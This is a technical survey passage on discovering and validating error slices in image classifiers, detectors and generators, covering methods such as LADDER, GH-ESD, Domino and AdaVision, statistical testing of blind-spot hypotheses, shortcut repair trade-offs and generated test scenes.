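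On chest X-rays, LADDER found the classifier's known reliance on chest tubes. The classifier detected about 98% of collapsed lungs in the group with tubes and 31% in the group without. This gap may be exaggerated, because LADDER sorts the images using the classifier's own features, along a direction that separates correct cases from errors. An image may therefore score low partly because the classifier got it wrong, rather than because it shows no tube. In the same paper's repair experiment, the original classifier scored 60.3% on patients without tubes, though the researchers may have measured this differently.

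The averaging may also let sentences about common causes crowd out those about rarer ones, since a cause that accounts for 5% of a class's errors contributes only 5% of the average for misclassified images. LADDER also depends on good text. On everyday photographs, captions from a vision-language model worked about as well as real ones, but on chest X-rays, real radiology reports worked better than generated ones.

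The hypotheses seem to have been useful for repairing models. On Waterbirds, Ghosh and colleagues retrained the classifier's last layer on data balanced for each suspected attribute. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 69.1% to 91.4%, compared with 88.2% for a method that needs people to label the groups.

It is harder to tell whether LADDER recovers known failures better than other methods do. Ghosh and colleagues found that it beat Domino in all their experiments. But *GH-ESD*, which takes its Waterbirds figures from the original papers, lists a precision-at-10 of 0.86 for LADDER and 1.00 for Domino. In *CB-SLICE*, Domino scored only 0.53 on an ordinary network. The models and data splits differ, so comparing scores across papers means little.

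### VISLIX's explanations of individual errors

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an interactive tool for object detectors that groups individual mistakes instead of whole images. For each mistake, the tool embeds the region around the object and a larger region that includes its surroundings, then joins the two embeddings. It clusters the mistakes using these joined embeddings.

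A vision-language model, LLaVA, then answers fixed questions about each mistake, such as what the weather is like and whether something blocks the view. GPT-3.5 generates up to ten follow-up questions and writes an explanation from the answers. Finally, it summarizes the explanations in each cluster, leaving out those least like the others. Users can edit the summaries, search for errors by description, or create their own group by drawing around an area on a map of the errors.

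Six engineers with experience in driver assistance or automated driving tried the tool. One noticed a dense area on the map that the algorithm had not returned as a group, and found that it contained many people with horses. Only 32% of the person detections there were correct.

Another engineer suspected that a car detector had trouble with snow and searched its errors for snowy images. The resulting group contained five false detections and eight missed cars. The tool then added correct detections that were close enough in the embedding, and gave a precision of 0.38 (the share of detections that were correct) and a recall of 0.27 (the share of cars detected). These figures imply only three correct detections. The result was a good reason to collect snowy images, but the group was too small and too skewed towards errors to measure how the detector performs in snow.

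Yan and colleagues also trained the person detector further on images similar to those in eight groups the engineers had saved. Its average precision rose from 75.4% to 78.8%, while the same amount of further training on the original data lowered it to 72.7%. They tested the detector on the images in which the engineers had found the groups, so the gain on new images could be smaller.

Two of the engineers found some explanations superficial, and a few were wrong. According to one summary, a dog detector mistook towels and pillows for parts of dogs, but the detector had probably found only part of each dog, or a towel or pillow had hidden the rest. Most explanations of the individual errors were sound and included the towels only as surroundings, so the mistake seems to have arisen in the summary. An engineer can catch such mistakes by comparing a summary with several of the explanations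 it was based on.

Researchers have applied a similar procedure to AI agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reports 1,244 explained failures in 347 generated test environments. These failures yielded 536 descriptions, including one of an agent that keeps planning a required call but never makes it, so the run ends with nothing created. The descriptions average fewer than three failures each, so many probably rest on one or two cases.

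### GH-ESD's tests of hypotheses on individual objects

GH-ESD begins with hypotheses instead of groups or tags. Researchers at Apple first posted the method in December 2025 as *SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It works on object detection and segmentation, which means marking an object's exact outline, and has four steps:

1. **Hypotheses from general knowledge.** A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives a short description of the task, such as detecting bicycles, and lists situations in which a model might fail. Examples are "bicycle at night" and "bicycle lying on the ground". It also names attributes to examine in the data, such as what hides the bicycle.
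2. **Hypotheses from the data.** A vision-language model describes regions in a sample of the images, with attention to those attributes. A language model extracts the values that occur, such as "by a car" or "by a person", merges duplicates and writes each one as a phrase.
3. **A matching score.** For each object or error, a smaller vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, receives the image, the region's coordinates and a hypothesis, and answers yes or no to whether they match. The score is e^y / (e^y + e^n), where y and n are the model's raw values for the two answers. If y exceeds n by 2, the score is 0.88.
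4. **A trend test.** The method keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as the score rises.

The last step compares error rates instead of using a fixed error threshold. If bicycles behind people are a problem, the detector should fail more often on objects that clearly fit that description than on doubtful matches. In *SliceLens*, bicycles that better matched "bicycle at night" had lower error rates, so the method rejected that hypothesis.

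To measure the trend, GH-ESD sorts the objects with scores above 0.5 and fits a straight line to error against score within a sliding window. If the error rate rises from 30% at a score of 0.6 to 60% at 0.9, the slope is 1. The method keeps the hypothesis if the slope in any window exceeds 0.2.

This rule can be too permissive when windows are small. Suppose a window holds five objects with scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector fails only on the last. That single error produces a slope of 20, a hundred times the threshold. A larger minimum window would help, as would the paper's alternative test, which requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation. The two tests performed about equally well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.77 for the slope and 0.78 for the correlation. The slope test improved F1 by only 3.7% on average over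 a simple error threshold.

### The GESD benchmark

To evaluate the method, the researchers built a benchmark called GESD from about 12,000 images in three public collections covering everyday scenes, street scenes and faces. They ran four object detectors and one segmentation model on the images and pooled all the false detections and missed objects. Three senior computer-vision researchers studied these errors and defined 42 error slices, 21 for detection and 21 for segmentation. Examples are "closed umbrella missed" and "dumpster is mistakenly detected as truck". Annotators then spent 1,500 hours checking which errors belonged to each slice and correcting the outlines.

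Finally, the researchers replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the 42 slices. Real models made the remaining errors, unlike the planted failures in earlier benchmarks. But this edit also removed any failure that the experts hadn't listed. If a method proposed a true but unlisted failure, the edited data would contain no errors there, and the trend test would reject it. GESD therefore measures how well a method recovers the experts' list, and can't show whether it would find other failures.

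On the detection slices, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73. HiBug2 scored 0.63 with either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of language model doesn't explain the difference. When both methods used Gemini, their precision for the top five examples was nearly the same, at 0.78 and 0.77, and the gap widened further down the list. The original comparison in *SliceLens* reported a lead of 0.42 but did not include HiBug2.

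GH-ESD's list was also much shorter, with 102 hypotheses against HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations. This is a large practical advantage, since an engineer could read 102 hypotheses in an afternoon. Gemini judged that 74% of the hypotheses matched an expert slice and that together they covered 90% of the slices. For HiBug2, the figures were 36% and 71%. But Gemini had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses, so its judgements may be biased towards its own wording.

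A description can be wrong even when its precision-at-10 is high, so an engineer should look at the examples as well. For the expert slice "person in the car missed", the best match was "out of focus person", which scored 0.9. Nine of its top ten examples were people in cars, but an engineer who read only the description would collect blurred pictures of people. In the segmentation results, "airplanes with custom paint jobs" scored 0.9 for a slice about partly hidden aeroplanes.

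The researchers also used one confirmed hypothesis, about bicycles partly hidden by a person, to improve a detector. Further training that emphasized such images raised average precision for bicycles from 27.2% to 33.6%, while ordinary further training raised it to 28.6%. The training that emphasized these images also used a learning rate five times as high, which may explain part of the gain.

### General knowledge and data as sources of hypotheses

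On the detection slices, hypotheses from general knowledge alone had a precision-at-10 of 0.62, those from the data alone had 0.21, and those from both together had 0.73. The two sources shared 14% of their patterns.

The language model wrote the hypotheses behind the 0.62 without access to the images or the tested models' errors. It was given only the kind of object and the kinds of mistake to consider, yet it almost matched HiBug2, which tags the images. The choice of language model made little difference in a related test on image classification, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led to scores between 0.67 and 0.69. Such models seem able to predict much of what makes bicycles or faces hard to detect from general knowledge.

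This does not show that general knowledge is a better source of hypotheses about unfamiliar failures. The experts chose slices they could recognize and name, such as blurred faces and open books, and a language model's training text probably describes these difficulties. A peculiarity of one dataset, such as a mark on the X-rays from one age group, would be much harder to guess without looking at the data.

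The 0.21 figure also understates what data can offer. The language model chose the attributes before the vision-language model described the images, so even the hypotheses from the data depended on the language model's general knowledge. A fairer test would start from unrestricted descriptions of the errors, though the researchers restricted the descriptions to avoid noise.

The rise from 0.62 to 0.73 is not necessarily due to the data either. The benchmark scores each expert slice by its best-matching hypothesis, so a longer list has more chances to match. Asking the language model for the same number of additional guesses would show how much of the gain came from the images rather than from the longer list.

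## Testing a suspected blind spot on new data

A failure hypothesis such as "the detector misses bicycles behind people" is a prediction about images the engineer has not yet looked at. The images that led to the hypothesis are poor evidence for it, because the grouping method may have chosen them partly because the model got them wrong. For example, *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* describes a classifier that is right on 90% of zebras with people. Even if it got every image in the returned group wrong, it would be right on about 36 of 40 new images of zebras with people.

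Measuring accuracy on all the images that fit the description would correct this mistake. But a search that compares hundreds of groups will also find some on which the model did badly by chance. Accuracy on those groups will look too low even when measured on every matching image in the test set, so new images are needed to show whether the failure persists.

### What people conclude from a slice

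In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people who look at slices form correct hypotheses. They trained a ResNet-18 network to recognize objects in COCO photographs, without planting any failures, and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each returned four slices per object, 40 in all. For comparison, the researchers made 20 groups of images drawn at random from those the model got wrong.

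Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each saw the top 20 images from each of 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced the groups. For each group, they wrote one description that fit as many of the images as possible. Each group received descriptions from three students, which gave 180 hypotheses in total.

To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank images of the same object by their similarity to the description. They looked through the most similar images and kept up to 40 that fit the description according to a written guide. For "people feeding a giraffe", an image had to show at least one person, and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth. The people who applied the guide did not know which method had led to the description or how often the model was wrong on the selected images.

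The researchers then calculated

gap = accuracy on a comparison sample − accuracy on the images that fit the description,

and counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap exceeded 0.20. The comparison sample was the 100 images most similar to a plain description of the object, such as "a photo of broccoli". They left out hypotheses with fewer than 15 matching images, which reduced the number from 180 to 136.

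Of the 136 hypotheses, 70 (51%) were correct. Hypotheses based on Domino's slices were correct 73% of the time, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's slices and 35% for the random errors, with standard errors of seven or eight percentage points. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Domino's slices therefore seem to help, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses based on them were wrong. An engineer who collected training images for every hypothesis from PlaneSpot's slices would waste about half the effort.

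On average, participants' descriptions fit about 13 of the 20 images in the algorithms' slices and about nine in the random groups, but the number of matching images did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct. The rank correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among hypotheses that fit at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two algorithms.

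Johnson and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for the zebras, that the algorithms collect the images of a given kind that the model gets wrong and leave out the ones it gets right. Noise may also have hidden a weak relationship, since accuracy measured on as few as 15 images is often off by more than ten points. In either case, a neat-looking slice is not evidence that its description is right. The researchers propose that tools also look for examples that contradict the user's hypothesis.

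People also described the same slice differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, such as one that they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed. These figures may understate the disagreement, because the researchers counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were.

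Some of the disagreement may come from the slices. In a pilot study, participants who wrote free-form descriptions often named two groups, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". Grouping methods often merge separate blind spots, so both halves of such a description could be right. It is therefore worth having several people describe each slice independently and testing every distinct description.

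### How the choice of images changes the answer

CLIP tends to retrieve clear, typical views of an object, and models usually do well on these. According to the appendix of *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, the model recognized broccoli in 88% of the images most similar to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli images. The researchers therefore compared each retrieved sample with another retrieved sample. When they compared it with the accuracy on the whole class instead, the share of correct hypotheses fell from 51% to 37%.

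They also tried searching for images that resembled the description more than they resembled the plain name of the object, again comparing the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the whole class. With this search, the share of correct hypotheses rose to 68%. In a trial with five descriptions, it found more matching images, but the model was right on 30% of them, compared with 47% of the matching images from the ordinary search. The descriptions were the same, so the search method alone changed the measured accuracy by 17 points, nearly as much as the gap the researchers required.

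Domino came first, PlaneSpot second and the random errors last under all three methods. That ranking is more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

The researchers also drew all these images from the test set in which the algorithms had found the slices. Their check therefore corrects for slices that include only the images of a given kind that the model got wrong, but not for patterns that arose by chance in that test set. A hypothesis could pass the check and still fail on new photographs.

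### What chance can produce

The group of 14 cluttered or blurred dog photographs from Alblas and colleagues shows how much chance can matter. Their classifier was right on 90% of all the photographs but on only 10 of these 14. If its errors fell at random, the probability of at least four errors among 14 images would be

1 − Σ C(14, i) · 0.1ⁱ · 0.9¹⁴⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to 3,

which is 1 − (0.229 + 0.356 + 0.257 + 0.114), or about 0.044.

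The group would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance if it were considered alone, but it was the worst of nine. If each group has a 4.4% chance of looking this bad, the chance that at least one of them will is 1 − 0.956⁹, or about one in three.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of groups. With nine groups, the threshold for each is 0.05/9, or about 0.0056, so a group of 14 would need six errors instead of four. The blurred photographs may still be a real blind spot, and testing 50 new ones would probably settle the question. If the classifier got 14 of them wrong, about the same rate as before, chance would be a poor explanation, since it would produce that many errors only about three times in 10,000.

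Physicists call this problem the look-elsewhere effect, because an odd signal is less surprising when someone has looked for one in many places. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) compares it to subgroup analysis in clinical trials. A treatment with no overall effect may appear to work in a subgroup chosen after looking at the data, and testing for that effect in the same patients exaggerates the evidence.

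Even with a single hypothesis and new images, a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose that a model is right on 70% of a class, and an engineer wants to know whether it does at least 0.20 worse on images that fit a description. On 40 new images, the model is right 18 times. Its accuracy is 45%, so the measured gap is 0.25. The standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 40), or about 0.079, and the 95% interval is

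0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.079,

which runs from about 0.10 to 0.40. The model almost certainly does worse on these images, but the engineer has not established a gap of 0.20. If accuracy stayed at 45%, it would take about 380 images to raise the lower end of the interval to 0.20.

This calculation treats the 70% as exact. If it came from a comparison sample of 100 images, the interval would widen to about 0.07 to 0.43. Johnson and colleagues would have counted this hypothesis as correct, because they compared the measured gap, not the interval, with 0.20. Many of their individual verdicts are therefore uncertain, whether they accepted or rejected the hypothesis, though averages over 136 hypotheses are more reliable.

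### A procedure for the test

The statistician John Tukey distinguished between exploratory analysis, which generates hypotheses from data, and confirmatory analysis, which tests them on independent data. An engineer can keep the two apart by testing a suspected blind spot on data that wasn't used to find it.

1. Split the data before searching. The engineer can explore one part in any way and leaves the other unopened. With video, each recording should go entirely into one part, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
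2. Write down the description, the comparison group and the required gap before opening the second part. Another person should be able to tell from the description whether an image fits. Johnson and colleagues give the example of stop signs "far away from the camera", which leaves open how far is far. A limit on the sign's height in pixels would be clearer.
3. Draw images from the second part, or collect new ones, and have people who can't see the model's answers decide which ones fit. A random sample gives the fairest estimate, but if 2% of images fit, it takes about 2,000 to find 40. Retrieval with CLIP is cheaper, though the comparison images should then come from a similar search.
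4. Correct for the number of hypotheses tested on the new images. Someone who compares a thousand groups in the first part and tests nine descriptions on the second only needs to correct for nine. A filter such as the trend test in *GH-ESD* can shorten the list beforehand.
5. Look for a narrower cause inside the group. Suppose that 20 of the 40 images in the example above show night scenes, and the model is right on 4 of those and on 14 of the 20 daytime images. Its daytime accuracy is 70%, the same as for the whole class, so darkness may explain the entire gap. But the test images suggested this explanation, so it needs a new sample of its own.

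*Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the statistics, describes splitting the data into one part for exploration and another for testing as a way to avoid "double dipping", or using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. The main advantage is that the test remains valid however informal the exploration was. The disadvantage is that the test makes no use of the first part, and the second part may contain few or no examples of the group that the search selected. A blind spot with 30 images in a test set of 10,000 would have about 15 in each half, which is hardly enough to find or confirm it.

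*Chiseling* (2025) describes a method that tries to waste less data. The analyst starts with the whole population and shrinks it step by step towards a promising subgroup as the procedure gradually reveals the data. Along the way, the analyst can test whether the average outcome in the remaining group exceeds a cut-off. Each test uses part of a fixed allowance for false alarms. If the outcome is the model's error, this could confirm an error slice without setting aside a fixed half of the data.

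The Bonferroni correction is awkward when nobody knows in advance how many hypotheses there will be. Slice Finder, a tool described in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), instead uses alpha-investing. Each test draws on a budget, and each confirmed slice adds to it, so the tool can keep testing without a fixed limit. The technique keeps the expected number of false confirmations, divided by the expected number of all confirmations, at or below a chosen α. With α at 0.05, about one confirmation in twenty may be false.

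That is acceptable if the engineer only wants a list of images to collect. The stricter Bonferroni correction makes more sense before an expensive step, such as keeping vehicles off the road in snow, because it limits the chance of even one false confirmation.

### Repairs that make other failures worse

Once new images confirm a blind spot, the engineer will usually want to retrain the model. Retraining can lower accuracy elsewhere. For example, extra training on white, sitting teddy bears made a bear classifier slightly worse on unrelated slices of the data.

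In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied a more serious case, in which a model relies on several shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In their UrbanCars dataset, a model has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture shows a car on an urban or country background, beside an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training data, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time.

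The researchers then tried to repair the model with group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to groups with high loss and needs labels that identify those groups. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy dropped when one or both cues pointed to the wrong type of car, compared with pictures that had the usual mix of backgrounds and objects.

| Labels used in the repair | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
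|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Fixing the background problem more than doubled the drop in accuracy when the object was misleading, and fixing the object problem doubled the drop when the background was misleading. Using both sets of labels reduced every drop, but accuracy on the usual mix fell from 97.6% to 91.6%.

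When both cues were misleading, every repair helped, so an engineer who looked only at this worst case would see steady progress and miss the damage. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the pattern with a simple linear model. Each cue adds its strength to a total if it points to the right label and subtracts it if it points to the wrong one, and the model is right when the total is positive.

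Suppose a bird classifier gives the bird a weight of 3, the background 2 and a watermark 4, where misleading cues are subtracted and a positive total means the classifier is right. For a picture with a helpful background and a misleading watermark, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the classifier is right. If a repair makes it ignore the background, which had been compensating for the watermark, the total falls to 3 − 4 = −1 and the classifier is wrong. When both cues are misleading, the same repair raises the total from 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 to −1, so the repair improves the worst case but causes an error on the first picture.

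Alavi found the same pattern in a deep network, using photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark. Training the network to ignore the background raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading.

The repair images can also introduce errors. In the same experiment, Alavi replaced the bird in 5% of the edited training images with a bird of the other class but kept the old label. Accuracy on the worst-performing group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Engineers who use generated or edited images to repair a model should check a sample of them by hand.

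Addressing shortcuts together is one way to avoid trading one for another. Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture, such as pictures with swapped backgrounds. Another classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture resembles, and the method uses that estimate to weight the layers' outputs. On UrbanCars, the three drops in accuracy were only 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. But engineers have to know which kinds of shortcut to include.

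The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that a repair can also strengthen a model's reliance on shortcuts that nobody has found. Alavi demonstrated this by adding eight artificial shortcuts, such as coloured borders, to pictures of cats and dogs and repairing only four. Accuracy fell by 42 points on pictures in which only the other four shortcuts could mislead the model. An engineer who knew about only the four repaired shortcuts would have seen nothing wrong.

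After each repair, engineers should retest every known slice, report each result separately and search again for new slices. They also need to set aside some images for a final check, because a test is no longer independent once they have kept adjusting the model until it passes.

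## Generating or retrieving inputs the test set lacks

A grouping method can only find failures that occur in its data, so it will never return a group of snow-covered stop signs if the test set has none. An engineer can fill these gaps by retrieving images from a much larger collection or by generating them. Retrieval provides real photographs but is limited to what the collection contains. A generator can produce images of things nobody has photographed, though they may not show what the engineer asked for.

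### Searching a web-scale collection

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a tool that searches LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images from the web. These images have no reliable labels, so a person judges whether the tested model is right.

Suppose an engineer testing a detector types "stop sign". The tool uses CLIP to retrieve the images closest to those words and runs the detector on them. The engineer marks a few results as passes, failures or off-topic. For the next round, the tool blends the embeddings of up to three relevant images, preferring failures, and combines the result with the embedding of the typed words. It then retrieves the images closest to this mixture, which tend to resemble the failures and still show stop signs. A small classifier trained on the engineer's marks ranks likely failures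 first. After a few rounds, the engineer might notice that snow covers many of the missed signs and narrow the topic to snow-covered stop signs.

The language model GPT-3 suggests further topics. The prompts include questions, such as what conditions would make a stop sign hard to see, and earlier topics with high failure rates. The engineer ignores suggestions that seem irrelevant.

Forty people with graduate-level training tried AdaVision on models for classification, object detection and image captioning. Each spent 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and the same amount of time with a simpler version that only retrieved images for the words they typed. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve people found at least two failure-prone topics with it, compared with one person using the simpler version. For example, participants found that Google's commercial detector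 missed stop signs and bicycles when snow partly hid them.

Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino on six ImageNet classes. Each method supplied five descriptions per class, and they tested a large classifier, ViT-H/14, on 50 new LAION-5B images for each description. The classifier failed on 28.5% of the images for AdaVision's descriptions, but on only 8.6% and 7.3% for two versions of Domino. The Domino averages exclude descriptions that were nonsensical or did not mention the object, which made up 62% and 33% of the two versions' descriptions.

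Much of this difference probably comes from the data. The classifier was wrong on about 11% of ImageNet's 50 validation images per class, so Domino had only five or six errors per class to work with. AdaVision's users could keep retrieving images until they had enough failures. The researchers also chose the five AdaVision topics with the most failures in each class.

The failures helped repair the model. Training ViT-H/14 further on 600 images from the 30 topics raised its accuracy on new images of those topics from 72.6% to 91.2%, compared with 82.5% after training on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects. Accuracy did not fall on 19 contrasting topics used to check for damage elsewhere, such as microwaves in kitchens when the repair involved bananas on kitchen counters.

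Retrieval works less well when a description involves several relations between objects, because CLIP often confuses these relations. A web collection is also a poor source of specialized images such as medical scans.

### Rendering scenes

In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) describe software that renders test images from three-dimensional models. The user supplies objects and backgrounds and chooses which properties to vary, such as orientation, zoom and lighting. The software searches combinations of these properties and records the tested model's answers.

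The researchers used it to study a ResNet-18 classifier. They placed a coffee mug in 408 environments and found that the classifier did best against uncluttered backgrounds such as skies and fields, although mugs are more common indoors. Varying two properties together revealed narrower failures. For example, the classifier usually recognized an orange at double zoom, but not in one well-lit mountain scene.

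The true label of a rendered image is certain because the renderer draws a specified object, but a classifier might respond differently to a photograph of the same scene. To check this, Leclerc and colleagues recreated ten rendered scenes per object in a studio, five that the classifier had got right and five that it had got wrong. Its results on the photographs and renderings agreed 85% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Agreement tended to be lower for metallic objects such as hammers, whose surfaces are hard to render.

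### Generating images from text

A renderer needs a three-dimensional model of every object, but a text-to-image generator needs only a description, or prompt. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, use such a generator in a method called PromptAttack. In one experiment, they searched for minivans that classifiers mistake for other vehicles:

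1. Experts list factors and their possible values. Here the factors were viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, whose values form 18,720 combinations.
2. An algorithm selects a subset in which every combination of values for any three factors occurs at least once. This reduced the number of combinations to 1,230.
3. A template turns each combination into a prompt, such as one for a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest.
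4. Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, draws 16 images for each prompt, or 19,680 in total.
5. The classifier gives each image a probability for a wrong class, such as "snowplow". The method ranks the prompts by the median of these probabilities, so that a few badly drawn images have little effect.

The second step saves the most work. Two colours, two backgrounds and two viewpoints form eight combinations, but four are enough to include every pair of values: orange, forest and rear; orange, city and front; white, forest and front; and white, city and rear. The minivan search covered every triple of values in the same way, but it could still miss a failure that requires four or five particular values together.

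For the snowy-forest prompt, the classifier VGG16 labelled 25% of the minivans "snowplow". ViT-B/16, another classifier, did not make this mistake when the researchers changed one factor at a time, but it labelled 300 of 1,000 images "snowplow" when they combined all the factors. Snow and orange paint are probably more common in pictures of snowplows than of minivans, and a view from behind would hide a plow.

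Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, start with only the name of a class, such as "fly". A generator draws many pictures of flies, and a captioning model describes those that the classifier gets wrong. The generator then draws new pictures from each caption to test whether the classifier fails on them more often. Finally, the method shortens the caption to find which part matters.

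With this method, the researchers found that a ResNet-50 classifier labelled 0.72% of generated images of flies on flowers as "bee", compared with 0.0014% of generated images of flies in general. It also labelled 1.73% of images of crayfish in nets as "chainlink fence", compared with 0.00047% of images of crayfish in general.

Measuring such rare mistakes can require generating millions of images. Wiles and colleagues generated images until they had 20 examples of each mistake, which took about 1.4 million ordinary pictures of flies. Three findings, including one about Persian cats, took more than 15 million images. PromptAttack used fewer than 20,000 images for its minivan search because experts had narrowed the possibilities beforehand.

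The generated pictures were also easier to classify. The classifier failed on 0.48% of the ordinary generated flies but on 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test set. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator produces more typical examples, so the error rate on generated images is not a good estimate of the error rate in use.

A generator that favours typical scenes can also hide a blind spot. When the classifier mistook Persian cats for snow leopards, the automatic search linked the mistake to green backgrounds, where the error rate was 0.0032%. The rate was five times as high when the researchers asked the generator for Persian cats walking in snow.

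### When the generator draws the wrong thing

In one of Wiles and colleagues' examples, the prompt described a saltshaker with a slice of lemon, but the image showed a lemon and no saltshaker. A classifier that answered "lemon" would be right, yet the search would record an error.

To see how often this happens, the researchers generated 2,000 images from simple prompts for 200 classes. The wrong object appeared in 3.95% of them. In 1.45% of the images, the object was not even in the right broader category, the kind of mistake that could affect their results. That rate is close to the 1.73% of netted crayfish that the classifier labelled as fences. More complicated prompts probably cause more mistakes.

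Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Atlas*, studied this problem by testing the generators themselves. Their method, FailureAtlas, combines 758 things with up to two of 437 attributes. It starts with prompts for a single thing, such as a dog, and generates 25 images for each. A vision-language model then chooses what each image shows from a list of options. A prompt counts as an error slice if its success rate is below 80%.

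The search next adds one attribute, then two. It skips extensions of prompts that have already failed, so if "dog" fails, it does not try "jumping dog". A small network also learns from earlier results which prompts are likely to fail, and the search tries those first.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method tested 439,467 prompts with about 11 million images and found 247,430 error slices. The generator failed on 21% of the single things and on 84% of the tested prompts with one attribute. The newer SDXL Turbo failed on 12% and 72%. Some of these failures may be the judge's mistakes, because its errors alone could push some prompts below the 80% threshold. Its judgments matched people's on 96% of things but only about 84% of attributes.

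These results matter for PromptAttack, which used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts that specify five attributes. A wrong attribute does less harm than a wrong object, though. If the prompt asks for an orange minivan but the generator draws a snowplow, the classifier is correct to label it "snowplow". The same label would be a real mistake if the generator drew a white minivan, although the description of the failure would give the wrong color.

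Running a second classifier on the same images can reveal whether they show the wrong object. VGG16 labelled 25% of the minivans in front of snowy forests "snowplow", while ConvNeXt-B labelled only 1% that way. If the images had shown snowplows, both classifiers should have labelled them that way. This check can confirm that the images show the intended object, but it can't rule out a failure that both classifiers share.

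Another check is to repeat the test with a different generator. Wiles and colleagues used DALL·E 2 to generate 30 images of ordinary flies and 30 of flies on flowers. The classifier labelled nine of the flies on flowers "bee" and none of the ordinary flies. This makes it less likely that the failure comes from a quirk of one generator, though different generators may make similar mistakes.

Real photographs provide better evidence than generated images. Metzen and colleagues retrieved 16 photographs from LAION-5B that matched the snowplow prompt. The classifiers each mislabelled six to eight of them as "snowplow", and even ConvNeXt-B got six wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that the blind spot is real and that the generated images greatly understated it for ConvNeXt-B.

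Wiles and colleagues' larger check was less reassuring. For 36 further findings, they downloaded the first 100 Google Image Search results for the ordinary and the discovered descriptions. The error rate was higher with the discovered description in six cases. In the other 30, the predicted mistake never occurred with either description.

The researchers suggest that 100 photographs were too few. This is plausible for rare mistakes, but not for white envelopes with a red dot, one of the 30. The classifier labelled 75% of the generated envelopes "ping-pong ball", so 100 matching photographs should have produced about 75 such mistakes. Either the search engine returned other kinds of envelope, or the generated pictures did not look like real ones. Before treating such a result as a blind spot, an engineer should inspect both sets of images and then test it on a proper new sample.

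### Driving and robot scenes

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly generated video to test vehicles and robots, whose actions change what their cameras see next. *HelloWorld* (2026) notes that driving logs contain only the routes and traffic a vehicle encountered, and presents a video generator that can alter both. The generator learns from recorded frames but must continue from frames it has generated, which remains a source of error.

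*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, describes a similar system for a two-armed robot. An image editor changes a photograph of the robot's workspace, and a version of the video generator Veo predicts what the robot's four cameras would show as it moves. The team edited the photographs to add coloured cloths, small toys, large toys or unfamiliar objects for the robot to handle, then recreated the edited scenes with real objects.

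The simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble and toys the least. But its predicted success rates were too low, so it was better at ranking conditions than at estimating how often the robot would fail. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

The team also generated scenes containing hazards. In one, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it, and in another it touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. The real robot did the same when the team recreated these scenes with props, which is good evidence that the two failures were not artifacts of the video generator.

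Other researchers steer the generator towards failures. In *StressDream* (2026), the user describes a harmful outcome and the method searches for a video in which it happens. The method did not produce outcomes that were implausible under its video generator, such as sweets spilling from a closed bag. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes training a simpler copy of a particular driving planner and using it to find scenes that would make that planner fail. Training two planners on 50 such scenes each roughly halved their collision rates in simulation.

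### Wide searches and open searches

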